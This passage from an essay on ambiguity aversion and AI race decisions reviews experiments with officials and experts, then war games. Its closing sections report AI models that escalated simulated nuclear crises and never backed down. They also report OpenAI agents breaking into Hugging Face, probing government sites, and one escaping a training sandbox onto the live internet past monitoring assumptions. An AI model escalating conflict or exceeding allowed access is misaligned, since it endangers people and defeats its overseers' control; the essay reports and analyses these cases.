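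Asking about several events avoids this problem. Suppose the possible outcomes of an AI race are that the United States leads, that China leads, or that neither does. Whatever a person believes, the probabilities they assign to the three single outcomes must average one third, and those for the three pairs (such as "China or neither") must average two thirds. Suppose their matching probabilities average 0.35 for the single outcomes and 0.55 for the pairs. These averages add up to 0.90, whereas an ambiguity-neutral person's would add up to 1, and the missing 0.10 measures ambiguity aversion. The averages are also only 0.20 apart, rather than the neutral 0.33, because this person treats unlikely and likely outcomes as if both were closer to even odds. Economists call this tendency insensitivity.

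Ambiguity aversion makes every ambiguous bet on a gain less attractive, whereas insensitivity makes bets on likely gains less attractive and bets on unlikely gains more attractive. Insensitivity has no effect at even odds, as in Ellsberg's two-colour bet.

Another weakness of urn experiments is that participants may distrust whoever filled the urn. Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, argues that people may be avoiding a bet against a better-informed experimenter rather than avoiding ambiguity. When Chen removed the experimenter's advantage by having participants generate the unknown odds, people preferred the ambiguous bet. In the hypothetical version, however, the ambiguous bets also paid slightly more, so someone indifferent to ambiguity would have chosen them too. Other attempts to remove suspicion have had mixed results. Chen reports that aversion disappeared in one experiment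 where fellow participants filled the urn, but that most people were still averse in another, where balls bouncing down a board of nails determined its contents.

If Chen is right, people should mind not knowing what a rival is hiding much more than not knowing what the technology will do. Urn experiments would then be a better guide to distrust between governments than to doubts about the science.

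Chen also cites a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 80 per cent of people still avoided ambiguity after hearing about Ellsberg's paradox. This is some evidence against Al-Najjar and Weinstein's expectation that people would be embarrassed once somebody explained where such choices lead, although telling people about the paradox is a weaker test than showing them how such choices could leave them worse off.

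### How common aversion is, and where it reverses

In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) gave 501 people in Germany a choice between bags of 100 coloured chips. Each person faced only one of seven bets and picked a winning colour before learning what the task was, so nobody could have rigged the bag against them. The table shows how many chose the bag with unknown odds.

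| Bet | Everyone | People clearly not neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| One-in-ten chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| Even chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| One-in-ten chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| Even chance of winning or losing €10 | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| One-in-ten chance of winning €10, otherwise losing €10 | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| One-in-ten chance of losing €10, otherwise winning €10 | 58.0% | 56.5% |

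A clear majority avoided the unknown odds only in the two even-chance bets that offered a gain. When people had an even chance of losing €20 and could win nothing, they split almost equally. For an unlikely gain, most preferred the unknown odds. Depending on the bet, between 63 and 82 per cent of participants gave matching probabilities consistent with neutrality, though some of them may have been mildly averse. The rest, as in earlier experiments, avoided ambiguity about moderately likely gains and unlikely losses, and preferred it for unlikely gains and moderately likely losses. These groups were small, at 13 to 26 people per bet. The paper appeared in 2018 under a milder title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, which seems a fairer description.

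A much larger study, *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), found more aversion. It tested 2,939 students in 30 countries using an urn of eight numbered balls. The premium for each bet was the difference between the sure sums a student would accept in place of known and unknown odds, divided by the size of the prize. For gains, students in every country were averse on average, and the overall premium was equivalent to about 8 percentage points of the chance of winning. For losses it was about 3 points, and students in Nigeria preferred the unknown odds.

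Insensitivity appeared in this study too. A straight line fitted to the results gives a premium of about 2 points for a one-in-eight chance of a gain and about 15 points for a seven-in-eight chance. For losses, the premium falls from about 7 points when the loss is unlikely to roughly zero when it is very likely. Aversion therefore faded where Kocher and colleagues' participants had begun to prefer ambiguity, but it did not clearly turn into a preference. L'Haridon and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their students never compared known and unknown odds side by side, which tends to weaken the effect, and the stakes may have been too low, since related work found a preference for ambiguous long shots only after the stakes were doubled.

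Individuals differ enormously, and the differences are largely unexplained. The best model in the 30-country study, which used students' sex, age, field of study and similar characteristics, explained 3 per cent of the variation between individuals. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, but not all of it. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, surveyed a broad population repeatedly and found that each person's attitudes were fairly stable over time, and similar for questions about financial markets and about climate change. They sort people into four types: nearly neutral, averse, seeking and erratic.

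### A long shot and a likely win

Under maxmin, the laggard, whose chance of winning may be as low as 0.1, has the most reason to be cautious. But the experiments suggest that it is the party least likely to be cautious about ambiguity. It faces a small chance of a gain and, if it regards subordination as a loss, a large chance of a loss. Two thirds of Kocher and colleagues' participants chose the unknown odds when they faced this combination.

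The effect is modest. Among their participants who were clearly not neutral toward ambiguity, the median person treated an unknown 10% chance of winning €20 like a known 15% chance. If a laggard does the same, the value of racing rises from 28 to 32, still far below a secure share worth 70. The reversal could matter only when the alternative to racing is already poor, because the share is tiny or the rival will almost certainly cheat.

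Ordinary ambiguity aversion is about as large as it would need to be to make the favourite settle, so the predicted choice depends on which study one uses. At a single estimate of 0.7, the 30-country results imply a premium of nearly 12 points. If the favourite treats its chance as 0.58, the race is worth about 67 and it settles. At even odds, Kocher and colleagues' median participant gave up only 2 points, and the median among those clearly not neutral gave up 7. Either discount would leave the race worth more than 70, so the favourite would still race.

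Applying the same premiums to the laggard that was considering a strike lowers the value of settling from its midpoint of 52.5 to about 47, racing from 44 to 40, and striking from 46 to 40. A government with the attitudes of an average student would therefore settle, whereas the maxmin chooser attacked. Striking loses the most value because it is the option most likely to succeed, and people discount likely gains most heavily.

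People in the 30-country study also disliked unknown odds of an unlikely disaster. Someone who thinks there is a small but unknown chance that AI will cause a catastrophe may therefore dislike that ambiguity more than someone who thinks a catastrophe is probable. The second person has better reasons to stop, but ambiguity aversion is not one of them.

### Games with other people

Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, designed a game about a shared danger, where the outcome depends on other people's choices, unlike in a bet on an urn. They ran it with 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population. Each person belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a common safe. A thief would probably take everything unless the group's contributions to better security reached a threshold of either €5 or €10. In one version, the players knew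 that the two thresholds were equally likely, and that the chance of theft was 10 per cent if they reached the threshold and 90 per cent if they did not. In the other three versions, the odds of the threshold, of the theft, or of both were unknown.

Maxmin predicts that people will give more when both are unknown. Suppose the other four members give €2 each. With known odds, a fifth member who also gives €2 has a 0.9 chance of keeping €3, worth €2.70 on average. Giving nothing means a 0.5 chance of keeping €5, worth €2.50, so a player who likes risk might well give nothing. With unknown odds, the worst case is that the group needs the full €10 and that theft is certain without it. Giving nothing is then worth €0, while giving €2 is worth €2.40.

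Ambiguity made no detectable difference to how much people gave. They gave €2.72 on average, and none of the three ambiguous versions differed from the version with known odds by more than about 10 cents, which is within the margin of error. Cabrales and colleagues conclude that policymakers facing ambiguous problems like climate change need not worry much about the ambiguity.

That may go too far. The participants were nearly neutral towards ambiguity on average when they priced bets on urns, so there was little aversion to produce an effect. Most groups also gave more than the €10 they could need, which left little room for fear to raise contributions. And the instructions didn't point out that the odds were unknown. But ambiguity-averse people gave slightly less than others, particularly when both sets of odds were unknown, and this is more damaging for maxmin. They may have worried most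 about paying for protection and losing everything anyway. If governments think like this, pessimism could reduce their spending on AI safety, because nobody can guarantee that the spending will work.

Cabrales and colleagues review a test of Eichberger and Kelsey's prediction that doubt about the other players has opposite effects in games of strategic complements and substitutes. The prediction held, and ambiguity affected people more in the games than in individual choices. The players were students in Delhi and Exeter. In each game, the choice predicted for a player with such doubt also had a fixed payoff. Between 50 and 73 per cent of students in one role chose it when playing others from their own university, but because the payoff was fixed, plain risk aversion could explain much of this. Players who chose the fixed payoff were, if anything, slightly less likely to avoid an urn with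 an unknown mix of balls, so urn choices may be a poor guide to how someone will treat a rival.

Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, tried to separate the two attitudes. Their participants played a stag hunt, which resembles the trust game between two states, and a market-entry game, which resembles chicken. In both, one action paid €20 or €15 and the other paid €25 or €5, depending on the other player. Participants also stated the sure sum they would accept instead of each gamble, and instead of lotteries that paid the same amounts at known or unknown odds. The median participant neither liked nor disliked depending on another person. But most participants were pessimistic about getting the better payoff in the stag hunt and optimistic about it in the entry game.

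For an AI race, this is close to the worst combination, because people were pessimistic in the game where pessimism destroys cooperation and hopeful in the game where pessimism would have made both states pause. Suppose a state in the earlier game of chicken expects its rival to race, but puts a weight g on the rival pausing. It values racing at 100g and pausing at 20 + 50g, so it races if g is above 0.4. If both states are this hopeful, both race and the result is catastrophe. However, the students' worst payoff was €5, and people might be less hopeful if the worst outcome were ruin.

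Bruttel and colleagues also review earlier work with conflicting findings on how people feel about depending on others. In one experiment, people paid to avoid it even though they expected their partner to treat them well. In another, 32 per cent of players sought the uncertainty of depending on others and 22 per cent avoided it.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, turned the commitment problem that Powell describes into a game for students in Nanjing. A rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights for all 20 tokens, which costs each side 5. In the basic version, the declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage therefore earns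 the declining player 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can offer at most 10 in that stage and has no reason to give anything later, so purely self-interested players should always go to war.

| Version | Prediction | Declining player attacked in first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | War | 56.6% |
| First-stage chance of victory 70% instead of 80% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player can bind itself to a later offer | Peace | 44.3% |
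| Players exchange messages for two minutes | War | 28.9% |
| Same opponent for all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens instead of 5 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token instead of 5 | War | 71.8% |

Every change moved the rate of war in the expected direction, but none moved it to 0 or 100 per cent. The smaller shift in power should have eliminated war but reduced it by only about a quarter. Commitment was no more effective, partly because the rising players, who needed to promise at least 11 tokens over the two stages, offered less in 42 per cent of cases. Even when they offered enough, the declining player attacked 32 per cent of the time.

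Talking halved the rate of war, although it was free and not binding and so in theory should have had no effect. Many pairs used it to agree on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks channels between Washington and Beijing are worth having before there is a treaty to discuss. But dominance in AI, unlike 20 tokens, has no obvious fair division, and the students did not have to satisfy generals or voters.

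The cost of fighting had the largest effect. When a war cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, the declining player attacked only 8 per cent of the time. Abbink and colleagues note the uncomfortable implication that building more destructive weapons may prevent wars.

Both players always knew the chances of victory, so the experiment tests Powell's argument and not the maxmin version of it. An obvious next step would be to run the same game but tell players only a range for each chance of victory.

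### Keeping to a plan

In theory, a cautious signatory could leave an agreement after receiving news it had expected. Caferra, Hey and colleagues looked for this behaviour in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*. Students in Bari divided a sum of money between left and right, saw which side had come up at random, and then divided what remained in the same way. They could only guess at the odds by watching a box of flickering coloured squares. The researchers fitted four models to each student's choices in 35 such problems.

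Expected utility best fitted the choices of 57 per cent of the 58 students who played for money. Another 36 per cent were resolute: they made a plan and kept to it even if they later wanted to change it. A further 5 per cent were myopic, choosing whatever looked best at each stage, and 2 per cent were sophisticated, planning around their own future choices. Among another 58 students who played for imaginary money, 9 per cent were myopic and 24 per cent were resolute.

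If governments behaved like these students, few would sign an agreement and later leave it. But the experiment involved very little ambiguity that could lead students to go back on their first decision. In the fitted models, no student's range of probabilities extended more than 5 per cent above or below the true chance, so an even chance became at most a range from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent. The same student also made both decisions, moments apart, whereas a treaty has to last through years of news and several changes of government.

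### From small bets to AI policy

These experiments show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Kocher and colleagues warn that the measured degree of aversion depends on details of the design, and the gap between their 2 points and the 8 points in the 30-country study supports this. The finding that aversion is weaker for unlikely gains than for likely ones is much more reliable than any particular estimate of the premium.

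The small stakes matter most where they change the direction of a result. The students in Abbink and colleagues' experiment earned about $10 each, and losing a few tokens is very different from losing a city. If a taste for ambiguous long shots grows with the stakes, experiments with modest prizes understate how attractive a desperate race might look to the side that is behind. They could equally overstate it, because no experiment has offered participants a long shot that might kill them.

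The participants also knew exactly what each outcome would pay. A government choosing whether to race doesn't know what dominance is worth or whether it has listed all the outcomes. Measuring how people feel about unknown odds of winning €20 doesn't show how they handle an unknown prize. Evidence that these attitudes carry over to real decisions is mixed. von Gaudecker and colleagues found that ambiguity attitudes help predict who holds risky investments, while l'Haridon and colleagues cite a large field experiment in India in which measured ambiguity aversion was unrelated to who bought insurance.

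Nearly all the participants decided alone and anonymously. L'Haridon and colleagues assured students of their anonymity because people may become more averse to ambiguity when others can judge their choices. A minister who loses a gamble at unknown odds has to explain it to a parliament, so might well be more cautious than a student. The results apply more directly to voters, who would judge the minister's explanation.

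## Studies of officials, experts and other professionals

People who negotiate treaties or price insurance deal with uncertainty for a living, so they might treat unknown odds differently from students. Their training might have reduced their ambiguity aversion, or their experience made them warier. Researchers have tested such people at conferences, online and at military colleges.

### Climate negotiators in Paris

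In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti report an experiment they ran at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries. Forty-three were government negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the rest came from campaign groups or research.

Each person compared Ellsberg's known urn with three others. In the first, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. In the second, two experts with excellent records disagreed about the unknown contents, one saying that all the balls were red and the other that all were black. The third was Ellsberg's unknown urn. People chose which colour to bet on and could say they were indifferent between urns. A correct bet paid €50, but only one participant in fifty played for real money. Berger and Bosetti also gave the choices to 189 students at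 Bocconi University, for a prize of €15.

| Compared with the known urn | Policymakers who avoided it | Policymakers who were indifferent | Students who avoided it | Students who were indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 30.0% | 51.2% | 17.5% | 70.9% |
| Experts disagree | 51.2% | 28.8% | 62.4% | 31.2% |
| Unknown mix | 57.5% | 27.5% | 70.4% | 20.6% |

Most of the policymakers avoided the unknown mix, though a smaller share than among the students. Another 15 per cent preferred the unknown mix to the known urn, compared with 9 per cent of students. The difference may come from who was tested or from the smaller chance of being paid.

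The urn with the disagreeing experts is the closest to a government's position, since ministers often hear confident advisers contradict one another. Half the policymakers (41) avoided it, and 34 of them also avoided the urn with the unknown mix. So disagreement between experts seems to put people off much as having no information does.

### Mistake or preference

The coin-toss urn tests whether people can combine the stages of a two-stage gamble, or compound risk. It gives the same even chance of winning as the known urn, so anyone who prefers one to the other has probably made a mistake. The same mistake could explain ambiguity aversion. Someone might think of the unknown urn as a lottery over all the mixes it could contain, fail to combine the stages, and undervalue the bet. In 2007 Yoram Halevy found that the students who misjudged compound risks were mostly the same ones who cared about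 ambiguity, and suggested that the mistake explained their attitude to ambiguity.

If Halevy is right, an adviser could remove a leader's ambiguity aversion with a short calculation. A favourite inclined to settle would then value the race at 76 and choose to race. If the aversion is a preference, the calculation would have no effect.

The Paris results only partly fit Halevy's explanation. Of the 41 policymakers who were indifferent to the coin toss, 54 per cent still avoided the unknown mix, compared with 62 per cent of the 39 who were not indifferent. The two groups differed most in the share who were neutral towards ambiguity, which was 41 per cent in the first group and 13 per cent in the second. Berger and Bosetti also found that people who came from richer countries or were better with numbers handled the coin toss much better, but were no more likely to be neutral towards ambiguity.

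A stronger test needs people who rarely make mistakes with probabilities. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti recruited such people for *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* at the 2018 International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin. The 84 participants had 13 years of relevant experience on average, and nine in ten held at least a master's degree. They bet on the colour of a card for €200, and 125 students did the same for €20. The table shows how much of a bet's value people would give up, on average, to swap the deck for one with equal numbers of red and black cards.

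| Deck | Actuaries | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between all red and all black | −1% | 1% |
| Coin toss between 25% red and 75% red | 2% | 14% |
| All red or all black, at unknown odds | 12% | 13% |
| 25% red or 75% red, at unknown odds | 11% | 18% |
| Unknown mix | 19% | 19% |

Students and actuaries disliked the unknown mix equally, but the harder coin toss bothered the students a good deal and the actuaries hardly at all. The premiums for the harder coin toss and the unknown mix had a correlation of 0.48 among students and 0.11 among actuaries, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all the actuaries who misjudged compound risks also cared about ambiguity, but 43 per cent of those who cared about ambiguity had judged the compound risks correctly.

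This is good evidence that ambiguity aversion does not depend on bad arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the aversion is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object mainly to how such preferences lead people to behave over time. A person who calculates perfectly can still pay to avoid information, and the actuaries never faced a choice of that kind.

Reducing the value of an even chance by a fifth lowers it by between 9 and 10 percentage points. The favourite in the running example settles if it discounts its chance by more than 7.5 points, so an average actuary's aversion would be just enough to make it settle, assuming the aversion is as strong at a 0.7 chance as at even odds.

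### Doctors and a new disease

Professionals might do better with events they understand than with artificial urns and cards. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are physicians rational under ambiguity?*, tested this in April 2020 by offering American physicians and members of the public bets on how severe COVID-19 would become and on the US stock market. The physicians were only slightly averse to ambiguity, but they were very insensitive, treating likely and unlikely events as much more alike than they should have. They did better than the public on the stock market but not on COVID-19, which was closer to their field.

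The distinction between aversion and insensitivity could decide whether a government races. For the averse and insensitive person in the earlier example of matching probabilities, aversion alone would lower a chance of 0.7 to 0.65. The race would then be worth 72, and the favourite would still race. Adding insensitivity would lower the chance to 0.57 and the value of the race to about 66, so the favourite would settle.

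Gao and colleagues regard insensitivity as the irrational part. They write that economists still argue about whether aversion is irrational, while most see insensitivity as a cognitive limitation, partly because others can exploit it for money. But they point out that in one version of alpha-maxmin, the insensitivity index equals the width of the set of priors. On that reading, the physicians may have recognised how little anyone knew about a new virus. A wide set of priors seems reasonable for April 2020, and it would be equally reasonable for a race to superintelligence. It is therefore hard to say whether a government that settled because of insensitivity would be confused or well informed.

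### Security officials and disputed intelligence

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, studied decisions closer to the choice of whether to attack. They recruited 223 officers and civilian officials at the US National War College and described three proposals to them: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each description included a probability, such as a 60 or 75 per cent chance that the hostages were in a certain compound, and information on whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further study might change their view. The researchers varied each of these at random, so they could measure the effect of weak or disputed evidence at a given probability.

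Disagreement among analysts made officials less willing to act. Unreliable evidence seemed to have the same effect, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). An expected utility maximiser who accepted the stated probability would have ignored the disagreement and the unreliability, except as reasons to wait for better information.

Officials wanted to wait when further study might change the analysts' minds, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When further study would probably change nothing, support for waiting was 5.0 on a seven-point scale if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they did not. This reluctance to act on disputed odds, even when delay would teach them little, looks like ambiguity aversion, but officials may instead have read "60 per cent, but we disagree" as meaning less than 60 per cent.

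This reluctance should make a preventive strike less likely, because the evidence about a rival's AI programme would almost certainly be disputed. It does less to encourage a settlement. All three proposals asked officials to change what they were doing, and a government already racing might want solid evidence before it stopped.

President George W. Bush showed the same caution in 2007. The director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told him that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but gave this judgement with low confidence because he could find no other parts of the programme. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that he would not strike. The reactor was also years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. Waiting would seem riskier to a laggard that thought its rival was months from a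 decisive advantage. Despite American caution, Israel bombed the reactor later that year.

Ambiguity aversion suggests that precise odds should make people more willing to act than vague ones. A similar worry is common among intelligence analysts, who fear that numbers look more scientific than they are and will embolden decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this worry in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Some participants read that hostages were "likely" to be in a compound, and others that the chance was 65 per cent.

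Using numbers instead of words made people more cautious, if it had any effect. Among 199 officials in one military programme, support for a rescue averaged 5.3 out of 7 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait. An online sample of 1,458 people reacted similarly. But in the main sample of 208 officials, who judged three kinds of operation, the overall difference was 0.1 and could easily have been chance.

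This doesn't refute ambiguity aversion, because the words may have sounded more encouraging than the numbers. In the rescue scenario, the numbers were a 65 per cent chance that the hostages were there and an 80 per cent chance of getting them out alive if they were, which makes the overall chance of success 52 per cent. People who read "likely" and "very likely" have less reason to combine the two chances. An adviser who replaced "we would probably win the race" with "70 per cent" might therefore make a government more careful, even though the number sounds more certain.

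### Officials who see too little ambiguity

People can act on a dislike of ambiguity only if they notice the ambiguity. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), the largest study of officials' judgement, analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. Most of the questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO spends more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about future events.

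Statements that officials thought 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to every question. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Their forecasts were, if anything, worse than their other answers.

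If an official puts the chance of winning a race at 0.9 and thinks it could not be lower than 0.85, racing is worth at least 88 by the official's estimate. The official therefore chooses to race under every decision rule that considers only chances within that range, including maxmin. If the true chance is 0.57, racing is worth about 66 and even an expected utility maximiser should settle. Friedman advises that when officials think something is likely, they should put its chance closer to 60 per cent than to 90. In this example, following that advice would do more to bring about a settlement than any amount of ambiguity aversion.

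However, the survey measured whether officials' probabilities were too extreme, not whether they would accept a range of probabilities. An official could answer 90 per cent while accepting that the probability might be 60. People who are too sure of their answers probably also consider too narrow a range, but this is an inference.

Officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were asked about. Some were asked the chance that A had killed more people than B, and others the chance that B had killed more than A. Their average estimates added up to about 110 per cent. An agency might therefore overestimate the chance of cheating if asked "Is the rival cheating?" and the chance of winning if asked "Will we win?" Both errors make a settlement look worse. The second is probably too small to start a race by itself, because two expected utility maximisers would both choose to race only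 if their estimates of winning added up to more than 125 per cent.

The officials answered quickly, and careful analysis may produce less overconfidence. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. It also seems possible to reduce the officials' overconfidence. Some officials spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' errors, and their answers were noticeably more accurate, almost entirely because they expressed less certainty.

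### Who has not been tested

None of these experiments offered Ellsberg's bets to military officers, and none included AI researchers or AI laboratory staff. The Paris negotiators are the closest to a sample of diplomats. Berger and Bosetti list earlier experiments that found ambiguity aversion among business owners, trade union leaders, managers, farmers and children, so it would be surprising if AI researchers showed none. Their mathematical training makes them more like the actuaries than the students, but the actuaries were just as averse as the students. However, people who choose to work at a company racing to build AI may be unusually comfortable with unknown odds, or unusually sure that they know the odds.

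### From individuals to governments

Governments rarely let one person decide something as large as whether to race for advanced AI or settle. Berger and Bosetti doubt the traditional view that officials represent wider interests, so their personal attitudes hardly matter. They point out that negotiators have considerable autonomy, but add that the influence of personal attitudes depends on how the decision is made.

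A committee's voting rule can greatly change how often it settles, even if its members' attitudes stay the same. Suppose a committee has seven members drawn at random from people like the Paris participants. Those who avoid the unknown urn want to settle, and everyone else wants to race. A majority would favour settling about 66 per cent of the time. If racing required unanimous consent, at least one member would block it more than 99 per cent of the time. If settling required unanimous consent, it would pass about 2 per cent of the time.

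A committee can also behave as if it were sensitive to ambiguity even when none of its members is. Suppose each member maximises expected utility using a single estimate of p, and these estimates range from 0.5 to 0.9. Members whose estimates are below 0.625 want to settle, and the rest want to race. If any change of policy must be unanimous, the committee keeps its existing policy, as a single chooser following Bewley's rule would with that set of priors.

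Other procedures hide ambiguity from the decision-maker. During the search for Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama asked advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95 per cent, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Other analysts settled on about 40, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Obama later called it a "55-45 situation" and ordered the raid.

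Obama heard the separate estimates and asked why they differed. Morell explained that the counterterrorism team trusted its methods after recent successes, whereas his own experience with the intelligence on Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. If an agency had averaged the estimates first, Obama would have received one number and no sign that anyone disagreed. A leader told only that the chance of winning an AI race is 70 per cent would likewise see no sign of disagreement. Even a very ambiguity-averse leader would then race, because the average hides the ambiguity.

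It is unclear whether discussion makes groups more sensible. Friedman reports that groups with varied opinions sometimes correct their members' biases, while members of like-minded groups can push each other to extremes. A security council whose members all believe in winning the race might therefore become more confident than any of them was at the start.

Leaders also choose on behalf of other people, which may change how they treat ambiguity. Gao and colleagues deliberately had physicians bet for themselves, because advice to patients may also reflect worries about malpractice claims or about whether patients will follow it. The war college experiment suggests how public responsibility might matter, since officials gave the reliability of the evidence the most weight when they judged how hard an action would be to defend to the public. This would make a minister more cautious than a private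 gambler, but such caution favours whichever choice is easier to explain afterwards. A minister might well find it harder to explain settling and being cheated than racing and losing.

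## War games and recorded decisions about AI racing

No experiment has studied how a head of government chooses between racing for advanced AI and settling. War games put other people in that role. Heads of government do make public decisions about AI, but the record includes only the reasons those leaders chose to give.

### A race played at a table

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

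The companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Players then tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and usually required a government to take over the companies or partner with them. Even then, deception was common. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so reaching it did not guarantee dominance.

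The facilitators saw players become more confident in portraying the different actors, which is different from being confident of winning. Observers see a team's moves but not the odds it gave itself before each one, which they would need to know to tell which decision rule the team was following.

The facilitators' own views changed too, as they became more worried about a direct military conflict over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement would make losing the race less bad, so a laggard would have less reason to attack, but a favourite would also have less to fear from racing.

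The designers wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk and built it around conditions that resemble a race, so it is unsurprising that players raced. Their behavior when they were losing is more informative, although players who start a war in a game don't suffer its consequences.

### AI models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three AI models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move and stated its confidence in the forecast. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action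 with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were credible. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines had a large effect. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only 33 per cent of those with one, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to 75 per cent. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A maxmin chooser might do the same, since waiting would then lead to the worst case, but so might an expected utility maximiser that was almost certain to lose.

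Every game had a winner, decided if necessary by comparing the two sides' standing at the end. This scoring offered nothing like a half share worth 70 to each side, which may partly explain why no model gave way.

Payne also describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which AI models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so ruined them.

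These results show how the models choose, not how leaders do. In a 2024 study that Payne cites, models facing a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. The simulations matter more directly if governments ask such models for advice. Researchers could also use them to test for ambiguity aversion by checking whether a model acts more cautiously when it has less confidence in its forecast.

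### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes another pause as the company's second in three months.

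The best-documented pause began in September, when an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a way onto the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company explained, in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further.

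This explanation is about a failed assumption rather than a probability. While the assumption held, OpenAI could exclude from its set of priors any distribution that made an undetected escape likely. Once it failed, a maxmin chooser would have had to consider those distributions again, and would have stopped until it could rule them out. But an expected utility maximiser would also have stopped if the incident had raised its estimate of the danger enough. A fairly small increase might have been enough, because the pause lasted less than two weeks, ending on 1 October.

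On 28 September, OpenAI went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Training would stop unless somebody could justify continuing, which resembles Bewley's rule with today's AI systems as the status quo. OpenAI describes fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration.

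### Anthropic's delay

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and the delay did not follow an accident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would wait longer if needed.

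*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

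Lifland expects more from another Anthropic measure, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives.

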